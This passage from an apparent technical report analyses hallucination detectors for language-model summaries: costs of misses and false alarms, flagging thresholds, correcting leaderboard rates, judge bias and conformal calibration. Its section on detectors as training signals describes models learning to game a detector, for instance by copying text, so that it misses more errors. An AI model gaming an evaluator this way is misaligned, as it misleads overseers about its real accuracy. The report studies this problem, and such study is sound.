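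Hospitals could expect many more false alarms for each hallucination they caught than Ye and colleagues saw in their evaluation, because real errors are rarer than the program-generated ones used there. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would contain about 15 hallucinations. A detector with CuraView's sensitivity would catch 13 of them, but with a specificity of 95%, for example, it would also raise about 49 false alarms.

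Asgari and colleagues classified 44% of the hallucinations as critical, so a fatal dose error is a poor guide to the average harm from a missed hallucination, even in medicine. It would be more accurate to weight errors by the harm they could do, and to accept more false alarms on doses than on incidental details.

### The expected cost of a detector

The costs of the two errors can be combined into one figure. If p is the prevalence of unfaithful summaries, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per summary is

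p × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

Detector A has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, and detector B has the reverse. At a prevalence of 10%, their expected costs are

A: 0.1 × 0.7 × M + 0.9 × 0.1 × F = 0.07M + 0.09F

B: 0.1 × 0.1 × M + 0.9 × 0.7 × F = 0.01M + 0.63F

Detector B is the better choice if 0.06M is greater than 0.54F, which means a miss must be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Showing that a miss is worse than a false alarm, or even five times as bad, does not justify choosing B.

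There are also two options that need no detector. Using every summary unchecked costs 0.1M, because every unfaithful summary gets through. Checking every summary costs 0.9F, because every faithful one gets an unnecessary check. Including these options gives the following result:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Use every summary unchecked |
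| 3 to 9 | Detector A |
| 9 to 27 | Detector B |
| More than 27 | Check every summary |

If a miss does vastly more harm than a false alarm, checking every summary is better than relying on the more sensitive of two weak detectors. More accurate detectors are worth using over a much wider range of relative harm. In the October 2026 test on RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-6 Sol had far fewer misses and far more false alarms. If their error rates held for a company where 5% of summaries are unfaithful, Perplexity Decider would be the best choice when a miss did between about 0.9 and 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and GPT-6 Sol would be the best choice when it did between 19 and about 230 times as much.

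The formula leaves out the time spent on flags that turn out to be right. To allow for it, M should be the harm done by the error minus the cost of the check that would have caught it. M should also reflect which errors the detector misses. A detector whose misses are mostly true additions, such as "Dover, in Kent", does less harm than one with the same sensitivity whose misses are mostly wrong dates.

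The comparison also assumes that reviewers find the error in every unfaithful summary they check. In practice they miss some, which makes flags less useful and the extra checks caused by false alarms harder to justify.

### When to flag a summary

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single summary. Suppose the probability that it is unfaithful is q. Passing it has an expected cost of qM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Flagging is cheaper if

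qM > (1 − q)F

which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a detector should flag summaries that are more likely than not to be unfaithful. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a 10% probability, and if it is 99 times as harmful, to 1%. The common default of 0.5 is therefore right only when a miss is no more harmful than a false alarm, even for a detector whose scores are accurate probabilities.

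The rule is easier to apply using the cost of checking a summary, C, and the harm from an undetected error, H. F is then C and M is H − C, so the threshold is C/H. For example, if a check costs $2 of someone's time and an undetected error costs $100 on average, any summary with more than a 2% chance of being unfaithful is worth checking. If the reviewer finds only half of the errors, each check prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold doubles to 4%.

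A detector that judges single statements can use a different threshold for each kind of statement. With the same $2 check, a dose is worth checking if the chance of an error is above 0.1%, since a missed error would cost $2,000. The threshold for a ward name rises to 20%, since missing a wrong one would cost only $10.

The rule also shows whether to follow a detector that returns only a verdict. At a prevalence of 10%, about 25% of the summaries that detector A flags are unfaithful, as are 8% of those it passes. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold for checking a summary is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Both groups are above it, so someone should check every summary, whatever detector A's verdict.

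*HalluScan* showed that some detectors' scores are far from accurate probabilities, so applying the rule to them directly can let many hallucinations through. If labelled examples are available, it is safer to choose the threshold by measuring the misses and false alarms it produces, or to set it to meet a target miss rate.

### What false alarms cost

Each false alarm takes little time to check, but there can be a great many of them. In the example with 1,000 summaries, detector B flags 720 and detector A flags 120. At five minutes per check, that is 60 hours of work compared with ten. People use summaries to avoid reading the sources, but with detector B they would have to go back to the source for 72% of the summaries.

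Frequent false alarms may also teach reviewers to ignore flags. Seven out of eight of detector B's flags are wrong, so a busy reviewer could reasonably start dismissing them after a glance. Suppose reviewers properly check only a third of the flags, without knowing which are right. They will find 30 of the 100 unfaithful summaries, the same number they would find by checking all of detector A's flags, but they will have to check 240 summaries instead of 120. The one-third figure is an assumption, but if it holds, reviewers gain nothing from detector B's higher sensitivity.

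If the software discards flagged summaries without a check, detector B removes 630 of the 900 faithful ones. Some of these may contain information a reader needs urgently, such as a patient's drug allergy. Withholding such a summary could do as much harm as showing one that contains a hallucination.

When a detector wrongly flags a faithful summary, someone may have to write a replacement by hand, which can introduce errors and make the record worse. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues that counted inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations in discharge summaries. Summaries written by physicians averaged 1.82 errors each, compared with 2.91 for those written by language models.

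### Eighty-three false alarms for one more catch

Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off in peer reviews rather than summaries, but the detectors' task is similar because they compare claims in a short text with a long document. The experts found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. This rate is more realistic than that of most test sets because the hallucinations were genuine mistakes by reviewers.

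Lin and colleagues prompted general language models and also fine-tuned two of them, training them further on reviews into which a language model had inserted hallucinations.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 (100%) | 252 (22.1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 (100%) | 376 (33.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 (95%) | 337 (29.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 (85%) | 3 (0.3%) |
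| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 (80%) | 264 (23.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 (70%) | 388 (34.0%) |

Only the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 are worth considering when weighing missed hallucinations against false alarms. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught at least as many hallucinations as GPT-OSS-120B and the ordinary Qwen3-32B, with fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 caught more hallucinations than either version of Qwen2.5-7B, also with fewer false alarms.

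The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught three more hallucinations than Claude but raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra catch. It is therefore the better choice only if one miss does more harm than 83 false alarms. If it takes ten minutes to check a claim against the paper, each extra catch takes nearly 14 hours, or almost two working days. A hospital might well spend that long to find a fatal dosing error, but few conference organisers would do so to find one false statement in a review, even though such statements can mislead the people who decide whether to accept the paper.

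Lin and colleagues treat sensitivity as the main measure of detection because hallucinations are rare in real reviews. But rarity also means that raising sensitivity at the expense of specificity produces more false alarms for each extra hallucination caught. In this test, losing one percentage point of specificity adds about 11 false alarms, while gaining one percentage point of sensitivity catches an average of 0.2 more hallucinations.

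They suggest using the fine-tuned model as a first screen, which reduces the number of reviews from 1,161 to 272, and having a person or a stronger model make the final decision. A careful person could confirm all 20 hallucinations, but a stronger model might miss some. If Claude Opus 4.7 did the second check and gave the same verdicts as before, it would miss the same three hallucinations again.

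With only 20 hallucinations in the test, the fine-tuned model's lead of three catches could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 83% to 100% for the fine-tuned model and from about 62% to 97% for Claude. The difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance. Because the lead in catches is so uncertain, the real number of false alarms per extra catch could be well below 83 or much higher, and the fine-tuned model might not catch more hallucinations than Claude.

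Reviews also contain opinions, and reviewers sometimes quote exaggerated claims from the paper. Lin and colleagues found that these quotations caused some of the false alarms. Summaries contain fewer opinions about their sources, so the same detectors might raise fewer false alarms on them.

### Which error is worse

One missed hallucination is worse than one false alarm when readers will act on the summary without seeing the source, the error could do serious or lasting harm, and a person can quickly check any flag. A list of medicines in a discharge summary meets all three conditions. A false alarm can be worse when the software automatically discards flagged summaries, when readers urgently need the information, or when the likely errors are harmless additions.

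Faithful summaries usually outnumber unfaithful ones, so reducing misses can do more harm overall if it adds false alarms, even when a miss is the worse error. When 2% of summaries are unfaithful, detector B does less harm than detector A only if a miss is more than 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. At that rate, a newspaper that considers a miss 30 times as harmful should choose detector A, while a hospital that puts the ratio at 100 should choose detector B.

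## Hallucination rates and rankings computed with detectors

Every wrong verdict matters when a detector is used to screen summaries, but a leaderboard's hallucination rates can still be accurate if the errors cancel out. Misses lower a model's measured rate and false alarms raise it. The two rarely balance, so the published rate can be far from the true one. The ranking can also be wrong, because a detector's errors may differ from model to model.

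### Vectara's leaderboard

A model's hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard is the share of its summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5, excluding refusals. Vectara prompts each model to write a concise, factual summary that uses only the passage, keeps its tone and is no longer than 20% of its length. A model that cannot summarise a passage must reply with a fixed sentence, which counts as a refusal.

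In November 2025, Vectara replaced the leaderboard's 1,000 articles with a private set of more than 7,700. The median article in the old set had about 217 words, according to Tamber and colleagues. Articles in the new set can be as long as 32,000 tokens and cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, including a passage from an electronic device's manual.

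Measured hallucination rates were much higher on the new leaderboard than on the old one. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the old leaderboard from August 2025, lists the best models at 0.6% to 1.1%. When the new leaderboard launched in November, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

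Vectara attributes the rise to harder articles, and longer, more complex articles in the new set did have higher rates. But Vectara also changed the prompt, and the detector has changed since August, from HHEM-2.1 on the old leaderboard to HHEM-2.3 in DEV.co's May 2026 listing, *hallucination-leaderboard*. Long technical articles may also be harder for the detector to check, so some of the extra flags could be false alarms.

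The larger set does reduce differences due to chance. For an observed rate of 8%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.7 percentage points either way with 1,000 summaries and 0.6 points with 7,700. Neither interval accounts for the detector's errors, which adding articles does not reduce.

### Correcting the rate

Some of the flagged summaries are unfaithful and the rest are false alarms, so

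observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The correction's denominator is Youden's J, so it works only if the detector is better than guessing.

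Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.26 and a specificity of 0.96, roughly what MiniCheck 7B achieved on VeriGray's sentences. Per 100 summaries, it would flag the following:

| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.2% |
| 18% | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.0% |
| 30% | 7.8 | 2.8 | 10.6% |

An observed rate of 8% therefore implies a true rate of (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.22, or about 18%. A model that never hallucinates would still have an observed rate of 4% because of false alarms. The observed rate overstates true rates below about 5% and understates those above it. Because J is only 0.22, two models with true rates of 10% and 30% would have observed rates 4.4 points apart.

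The formula gives a negative answer if the observed rate is below 4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, sets such results to zero. On a leaderboard, a negative result is more useful as a warning that the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's observed rate of 3.3% would become about −3% after correction, so HHEM cannot have both a sensitivity of 0.26 and a specificity of 0.96 on that model's summaries.

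The published tests of HHEM mostly cover HHEM-2.1-Open, the downloadable version, but the new leaderboard uses a commercial version, so the tests do not provide better figures.

A detector's error figures also have to use the same unit as the rate they are used to correct. The figures of 0.26 and 0.96 come from single sentences, but the leaderboard counts whole summaries. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, has a similar mismatch. It measures sensitivity by type of defect, but its correction requires sensitivity for each turn of a conversation, so it presents the corrected rates only as illustrations.

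A near-zero rate from a judge with low sensitivity is evidence about the true rate if the sensitivity is known and applies to the summaries in question, although the same paper argues that it is uninformative. If 10% of 7,700 summaries were unfaithful, a detector that really caught 26% of hallucinations would flag about 200. A near-zero rate therefore means either that hallucinations are rare or that the detector cannot recognise the kind the summarising model produces. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the Bengali summaries because it could not recognise their hallucinations.

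### How precise a corrected rate can be

Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In the example, an observed rate of 8% would imply a true rate of 14% if the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, and 22% if it were 0.97.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the observed rate and in the detector's sensitivity and specificity. If the detector flags 8% of 7,700 summaries, and its error rates come from a test on 100 unfaithful and 100 faithful summaries, the interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 32%. With 300 unfaithful and 1,500 faithful summaries in the test, it runs from about 12% to 24%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from testing the detector, so scoring more of the model's summaries would hardly narrow the interval.

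Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a few faithful and a few unfaithful summaries, then deciding how many more of each to label based on which class's error rate contributes more uncertainty. This helps only if researchers can find enough unfaithful summaries, which are usually scarce.

### One error profile for every model

Vectara would have to assume that HHEM has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model's summaries to correct a whole leaderboard with one formula. The share of unfaithful summaries can differ between models under this assumption, but the assumption fails if one model's errors are subtler, or its faithful summaries harder to recognise, than another's.

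Suppose model X hallucinates in 20% of its summaries, but its errors are subtle and the detector catches only 26% of them. Model Y hallucinates in 12%, and the detector catches 65% of its more obvious errors. With a specificity of 0.96 for both, the results are:

| | True rate | Observed rate | Corrected with X's error profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Model Y | 12% | 11.3% | 33% |

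The observed rates rank Y, the better model, below X. Correcting both rates with X's profile widens Y's apparent disadvantage from 3 points to 13. Differences of this size are plausible, since MiniCheck 7B's sensitivity varied by as much between VeriGray and SummEval.

Specificity can differ too, because detectors tend to raise more false alarms on summaries that paraphrase heavily. Gemini 3 Pro's measured hallucination rate was about four times Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Without human labels for both models' summaries, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from hallucinations and how much from differences in HHEM's accuracy on their writing.

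Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal, although on exam questions rather than summaries. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. In biology, both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

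The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. A negative number means that Qwen appears to be ahead.

| Gemma's lead in biology | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one shared profile | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with labels for each model (PPI++) | 14.9 | 13.7 |

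The 95% confidence intervals for the uncorrected and shared-profile estimates exclude zero, so a researcher using either estimate would have reported that the worse model was significantly better. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear lead, even though the judges' J did not differ significantly between the models. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that one profile fits both models.

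PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from human labels on a sample of each model's own answers. It then adjusts the human result using the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on everything − judge's rate on the sample)

For example, suppose annotators find that 16% of a sample of summaries are unfaithful, and a detector flags 7% of the sample but 8% of all the model's summaries. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate is 16.4%. If the detector is poor, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, especially with weak judges. But the method needs new human labels for every model, which is expensive for a leaderboard that ranks more than a hundred models. In Fiedler's biology test, it ranked the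 right model first but greatly overstated the lead.

### Rankings compared with human labels

Tamber and colleagues compared two automated rankings of the ten models in FaithBench with a ranking based on human labels. One automated ranking came from Vectara's existing HHEM leaderboard, and the other from FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given human annotations of other summaries of the same article.

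An inversion is a pair of models that an automated ranking puts in the opposite order from the human one. Ten models form 45 pairs. FaithJudge's ranking had six inversions (13% of pairs) and the HHEM leaderboard's had 16 (36%). A random ordering would have 22.5 on average, and it would have 16 or fewer about 15% of the time. On this evidence alone, the HHEM ranking is not clearly better than chance, while FaithJudge's is.

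The comparison is less fair to HHEM than it looks. FaithBench has only 75 summaries from each model, so the human ranking is itself uncertain. A measured rate of 50% has a confidence interval of about 11 points either way, and models that close together could easily swap ranks. Bao and colleagues also chose the articles because HHEM and other detectors disagreed about the summaries, whereas the leaderboard ranked the models on its full set of articles. FaithJudge also had an advantage because it was given human labels for the same articles.

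The human ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. The figures of six and 16 come from a ranking that counts unwanted, questionable and benign hallucinations, and the models' order changes when only one of these categories counts. Leaderboards for hospitals and for search engines could reasonably differ on whether adding true information that is not in the source should lower a model's rank.

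Even FaithJudge's errors differed between models. It flagged fewer summaries by the Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than annotators had labelled unwanted, so its ranking probably favours those models.

Rankings also depend on which articles the models summarise. On Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard of 12 models, FaithJudge flagged 28 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72 summaries of FaithBench articles, the fifth-lowest count. It flagged 22 of the model's 150 summaries of RAGTruth articles, the highest count. The numbers are small, but a single hallucination rate cannot describe a model's behaviour on every kind of source.

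### Judges that favour their own model family

An LLM judge may err differently on text from its own family of models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls a judge's tendency to favour its own responses self-preference bias. Vectara, which sells a detector that is not an LLM judge, warns of an "echo chamber" when one language model judges another. This matters for public rankings that rely on a single judge, such as Galileo's Hallucination Index, which uses only GPT-4o.

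Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses with the FaithJudge method. The table shows the number of responses flagged out of 511. Of those 511, 222 were summaries and the rest were answers to questions or descriptions of data.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
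| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked its own model first. Gemini even put o3-mini slightly ahead of itself, although the other two judges preferred Gemini.

However, a judge could mildly favour its own responses without changing the ranks. Llama flagged 16 more of its own responses than of o3-mini's, while the other judges found gaps of 41 and 43. Llama might therefore have flagged its own errors less readily. But it found a gap of 39 between its own responses and Gemini's, close to the 41 that Gemini found, and chance could easily move any of these gaps by 20 or more.

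Such a table cannot show whether a judge favours its own responses, because a judge that flags few of them may be biased or may write faithful ones. A proper test needs human labels, so that researchers can compare the judge's miss and false-alarm rates on its own family's text with those on other models' text. Fiedler's biology test comes closer, since the correct answers are known. Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3 relative to Qwen almost as much as Mistral Large did. On those questions, a difference in how well the judges could mark each model's answers affected the ratings far more than any bias towards the Gemma family.

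A trained detector can also be more accurate for some model families than for others. HHEM's training data include labelled errors from GPT, Llama 2 and Mistral models, so it may be better at recognising errors typical of those families. A detector that is not an LLM judge avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but its own errors can still differ between the models it evaluates.

### Detectors as training signals

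The problem is worse when developers use a detector to select training data or assign rewards, because training then favours any output the detector passes, including hallucinations it misses.

Suppose 10% of a model's summaries contain an invented name and another 10% contain an overstated claim. A detector catches 80% of the invented names but only 10% of the overstated claims, and it wrongly flags 4% of faithful summaries. The developers discard every flagged summary and train the model on the rest. If the model learns to reproduce the mix in its training data, the figures change as follows:

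| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an invented name | 10% | 2.3% |
| Summaries with an overstated claim | 10% | 10.3% |
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Rate reported by the detector | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 45% | 23% |

The model has improved, but the detector now misses more than three quarters of the model's remaining errors. Correcting the new rate with the old sensitivity of 45% would give an estimate of about 6%, less than half the true rate. The detector therefore needs retesting on the trained model's summaries. A leaderboard that used the same detector would exaggerate the model's progress. Vectara keeps its test articles private, which prevents developers from training on them, but developers can still train against a similar detector.

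Rewarding a model for high detector scores can change its behaviour more than filtering can, because the model can learn new ways to score highly, such as copying. Tamber and colleagues note that a model that copied some or all of an article would technically avoid hallucinations. Vectara's length limit rules out copying the whole article but still permits a summary made of copied sentences.

Checking whether training has reduced hallucinations therefore requires a count that does not come from the detector. Seethakantha and colleagues made such a count in their May 2026 study of patient discharge instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, two clinicians independently marked the hallucinations in each summary, without knowing which model or method had produced it, and then resolved their disagreements. Their count fell from 29 hallucinations to 15.

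The clinicians' labels also show which errors each method removed. One of the two detectors, MedCat, links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard lists of concepts. The other is a language model prompted to mark errors.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
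| Revision guided by the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on MedCat-guided revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Training on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |

All of the improvement from training on MedCat-guided revisions came from a drop in unsupported additions, from 21 to seven, while contradictions stayed at eight. This would be expected if MedCat detected new medical terms but not false statements that use terms from the source. That explanation is incomplete, though, because MedCat-guided revision left only one contradiction when the model wasn't trained on the revisions. With counts this small, chance may account for part of the difference.

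Training on instructions written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. A likely reason is that the clinicians had information beyond the hospital-course notes given to the model, so their instructions taught it to add details missing from those notes. Detector-guided revisions were better training data in this case, despite the detector's mistakes.

The reduction does not seem to come from writing less useful summaries. Clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 after detector-guided training, and fluency stayed at 4.05. But Seethakantha and colleagues report each method's results with the better of the two detectors, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. They also tested two smaller models, with only one clinician counting hallucinations. The count fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B,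 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

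## Ways to keep the miss rate low

Lowering the threshold for flagging makes a detector miss fewer hallucinations but raise more false alarms. Some methods reduce misses while adding fewer false alarms, for instance by giving the detector more information. Others set the miss rate in advance or measure it in use. How low the miss rate needs to be depends on how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm.

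### Showing the judge annotated examples

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows an LLM judge the mistakes that other models made when they summarised the same article. It works in three steps:

1. Several models summarise one article.
2. People mark the hallucinations in these summaries, note the related part of the article, and label each hallucination unwanted, benign or questionable.
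3. The judge reads the article, the annotated summaries and a new summary, then decides whether the new summary is faithful.

FaithBench has ten labelled summaries of each article, so the judge could read nine with their annotations and assess the tenth. The table compares o3-mini's results with and without those nine examples.

| o3-mini on FaithBench | Best prompt without examples | With annotated examples |
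|---|---|---|
| Unwanted summaries flagged, of 396 | ≈ 174 (44%) | 322 (81%) |
| Consistent summaries passed, of 203 | ≈ 191 (94%) | 176 (87%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The examples led to about 150 more catches and 15 more false alarms. The trade-off would be worse on ordinary output, where most summaries are faithful. If 5% were unfaithful and the same rates applied, there would be nearly four extra false alarms for each extra catch.

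When Tamber and colleagues increased the number of examples, sensitivity rose and specificity fell slightly. Sensitivity likely rose in part because models make errors on the same passages, so an annotated summary may contain the mistake the judge needs to find.

FaithJudge still flags too few summaries. It failed to flag 74 of the 396 unwanted cases, 29 of the 67 questionable ones and 50 of the 84 benign ones. If all three kinds count as unfaithful, its sensitivity was 72%.

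How much examples help also depends on the judge and the articles. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 65.9% to 79.5% with examples, but Llama-3.1-8B scored about 61% with or without them. On RAGTruth's summaries, o3-mini improved only from 80.3% to 84.9%.

The main drawback is the human labour, because people must annotate summaries of every article. This is practical for a leaderboard that tests every model on the same articles, but a hospital has no annotated summaries of its next patient's record. Examples from similar documents might help, but Tamber and colleagues did not test this.

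### Passing only what the source plainly supports

A judge can pass the easy sentences and leave the rest to people. Ding and colleagues tested this on VeriGray in 2025. They had language models give each sentence one of the dataset's labels, which run from Contradicting to Explicitly-Supported. The usual rule passes a sentence if the model labels it Explicitly-Supported or Implicitly-Supported. The stricter rule passes only Explicitly-Supported sentences, and a person checks the others.

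Under the stricter rule, GPT-5 with retrieved web pages accepted over 60% of sentences, and less than 4% of those were hallucinations. Under the usual rule, it caught 72% of unfaithful sentences, and its precision implies that about 5.6% of the sentences it accepted were unfaithful.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 sentences are unfaithful, about the proportion in VeriGray. The stricter rule would accept roughly 600 sentences, including at most 24 unfaithful ones, and send about 400 to people, catching at least 126 hallucinations. The usual rule would send 160 and catch 108. The stricter rule therefore requires people to check roughly 13 more sentences for each extra hallucination caught.

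A better judge would not reduce this workload much. VeriGray's annotators labelled only 61% of sentences Explicitly-Supported, so even a perfect judge would send about 39% to people. The doubtful sentences are also spread over many summaries. If each sentence independently had a 60% chance of acceptance, only 8% of five-sentence summaries would need no check.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

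Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average rate of some error below a target. It needs labelled summaries, called calibration data, and a detector that returns scores.

Suppose a detector scores each sentence from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported) and flags every sentence at or below a threshold. Its owner wants at most 15% of summaries to contain a hallucination that the detector misses. The calibration set has 19 summaries, six of which contain hallucinations. The detector catches every hallucination in a summary only if the threshold is at least as high as the highest score among the summary's hallucinated sentences. For the six summaries with hallucinations, these highest scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

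If m of the n calibration summaries contain a missed hallucination, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

| Threshold | Summaries with a missed hallucination | (m + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5% |

The method therefore picks 0.5. The added 1 is for the next summary, in case the detector misses a hallucination in it. If that summary comes from the same population as the 19, it is equally likely to be any of the 20. At most three of the 20 contain a missed hallucination, so the chance that the next one does is at most 3/20, or 15%.

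This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the owner might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more. The 15% is also a share of all summaries, including faithful ones. In the example, the detector still misses a hallucination in two of the six unfaithful summaries, or 33%. If only 10% of summaries were unfaithful, a detector that flagged nothing would meet the target. An owner who wants to limit the miss rate itself can calibrate on unfaithful summaries alone, but a 5% target then requires at least 19 of them and a 2% target at least 49.

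#### Medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medical and biomedical summaries written by Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5 labelled the sentences of the calibration summaries. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, then rated each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average became the sentence's score. The system highlights sentences that score at or below the threshold and leaves the summary otherwise unchanged.

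The table shows results for a target of 15%, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets.

| Type of summary | Summaries with a missed hallucination | Sentences flagged | Hallucinated sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Radiology reports | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% |
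| Discharge summaries | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, GPT-5-mini missed at least one hallucination in 18.3% of the conversation notes. Calibration reduced this to 12.2% and raised the share of flagged sentences only from 11.7% to 13.7%. However, judged by GPT-5's labels, only about a fifth to a half of the flags were correct, depending on the type of summary. Scoring the sentences cost less than seven cents per document, even for the longest records.

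Bedi and colleagues also calibrated a rule that rejected whole summaries instead of flagging sentences. It met the same target, within chance variation, but rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no hallucinations.

Calibration cannot make up for a poor detector, which may meet the target only by flagging most sentences. On the conversation notes, AlignScore had to flag 66% of sentences to meet it, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B had to flag all of them. The share of sentences flagged also depends on the summarising model. The recalibrated system flagged 62% of sentences in GPT-5's conversation notes, compared with 14% in Llama's.

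#### Clinicians' labels and new data

The guarantee applies to hallucinations as the calibration labels define them. Bedi and colleagues therefore had two clinicians independently label 46 of the documents, and tested the existing thresholds against those labels. Counting each clinician's marks separately, the system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as hallucinated, or 88%. It missed at least one hallucination in 11% of documents by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's.

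Results were worse for the conversation notes, with shares of 20% and 27%, well above the 15% target, although these represent only three and four of the 15 notes. GPT-5 had labelled these notes more leniently than the clinicians, marking only about half of the sentences they considered hallucinated. Most of the 46 documents had also been used to set the thresholds, so the test was not fully independent.

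Errors that the labelling model and the judge share are especially hard to guard against. When Bedi and colleagues simulated calibration labels that overlooked the hallucinations GPT-5-mini was most likely to accept, the proportion of discharge summaries with a missed hallucination rose from 12.8% to 27.1%. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid relying on a related model, but it takes more labour.

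New documents can also be longer or shorter than those used for calibration. When the threshold was set on shorter discharge records and tested on longer ones, 17.5% of summaries contained a missed hallucination. The share stayed below 15% for the other four types of summary, and for all five when the threshold was set on long documents and tested on short ones. A long summary has more sentences where the detector can miss a hallucination, so a hospital that starts summarising longer records should recalibrate.

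A low miss rate does not guarantee that readers correct the errors a detector flags. In one study, three clinicians who also co-wrote the paper completed 75 reviews. Those who saw flags from an earlier version of the system edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags had no clear effect on which errors they corrected.

### Combining detectors

Someone using several detectors can flag a summary if any detector flags it, or only if most do. Suppose three detectors each catch 70% of unfaithful summaries and pass 90% of faithful ones. They check 1,000 summaries, 100 of which are unfaithful.

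If the detectors' errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of unfaithful summaries (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But suppose 20 of the 100 unfaithful summaries contain a kind of error that none of the detectors can recognise. Each detector catches 87.5% of the other 80, so its overall sensitivity is still 70%. The table compares the two cases, assuming false alarms are independent in both.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared blind spot | False alarms |
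|---|---|---|---|
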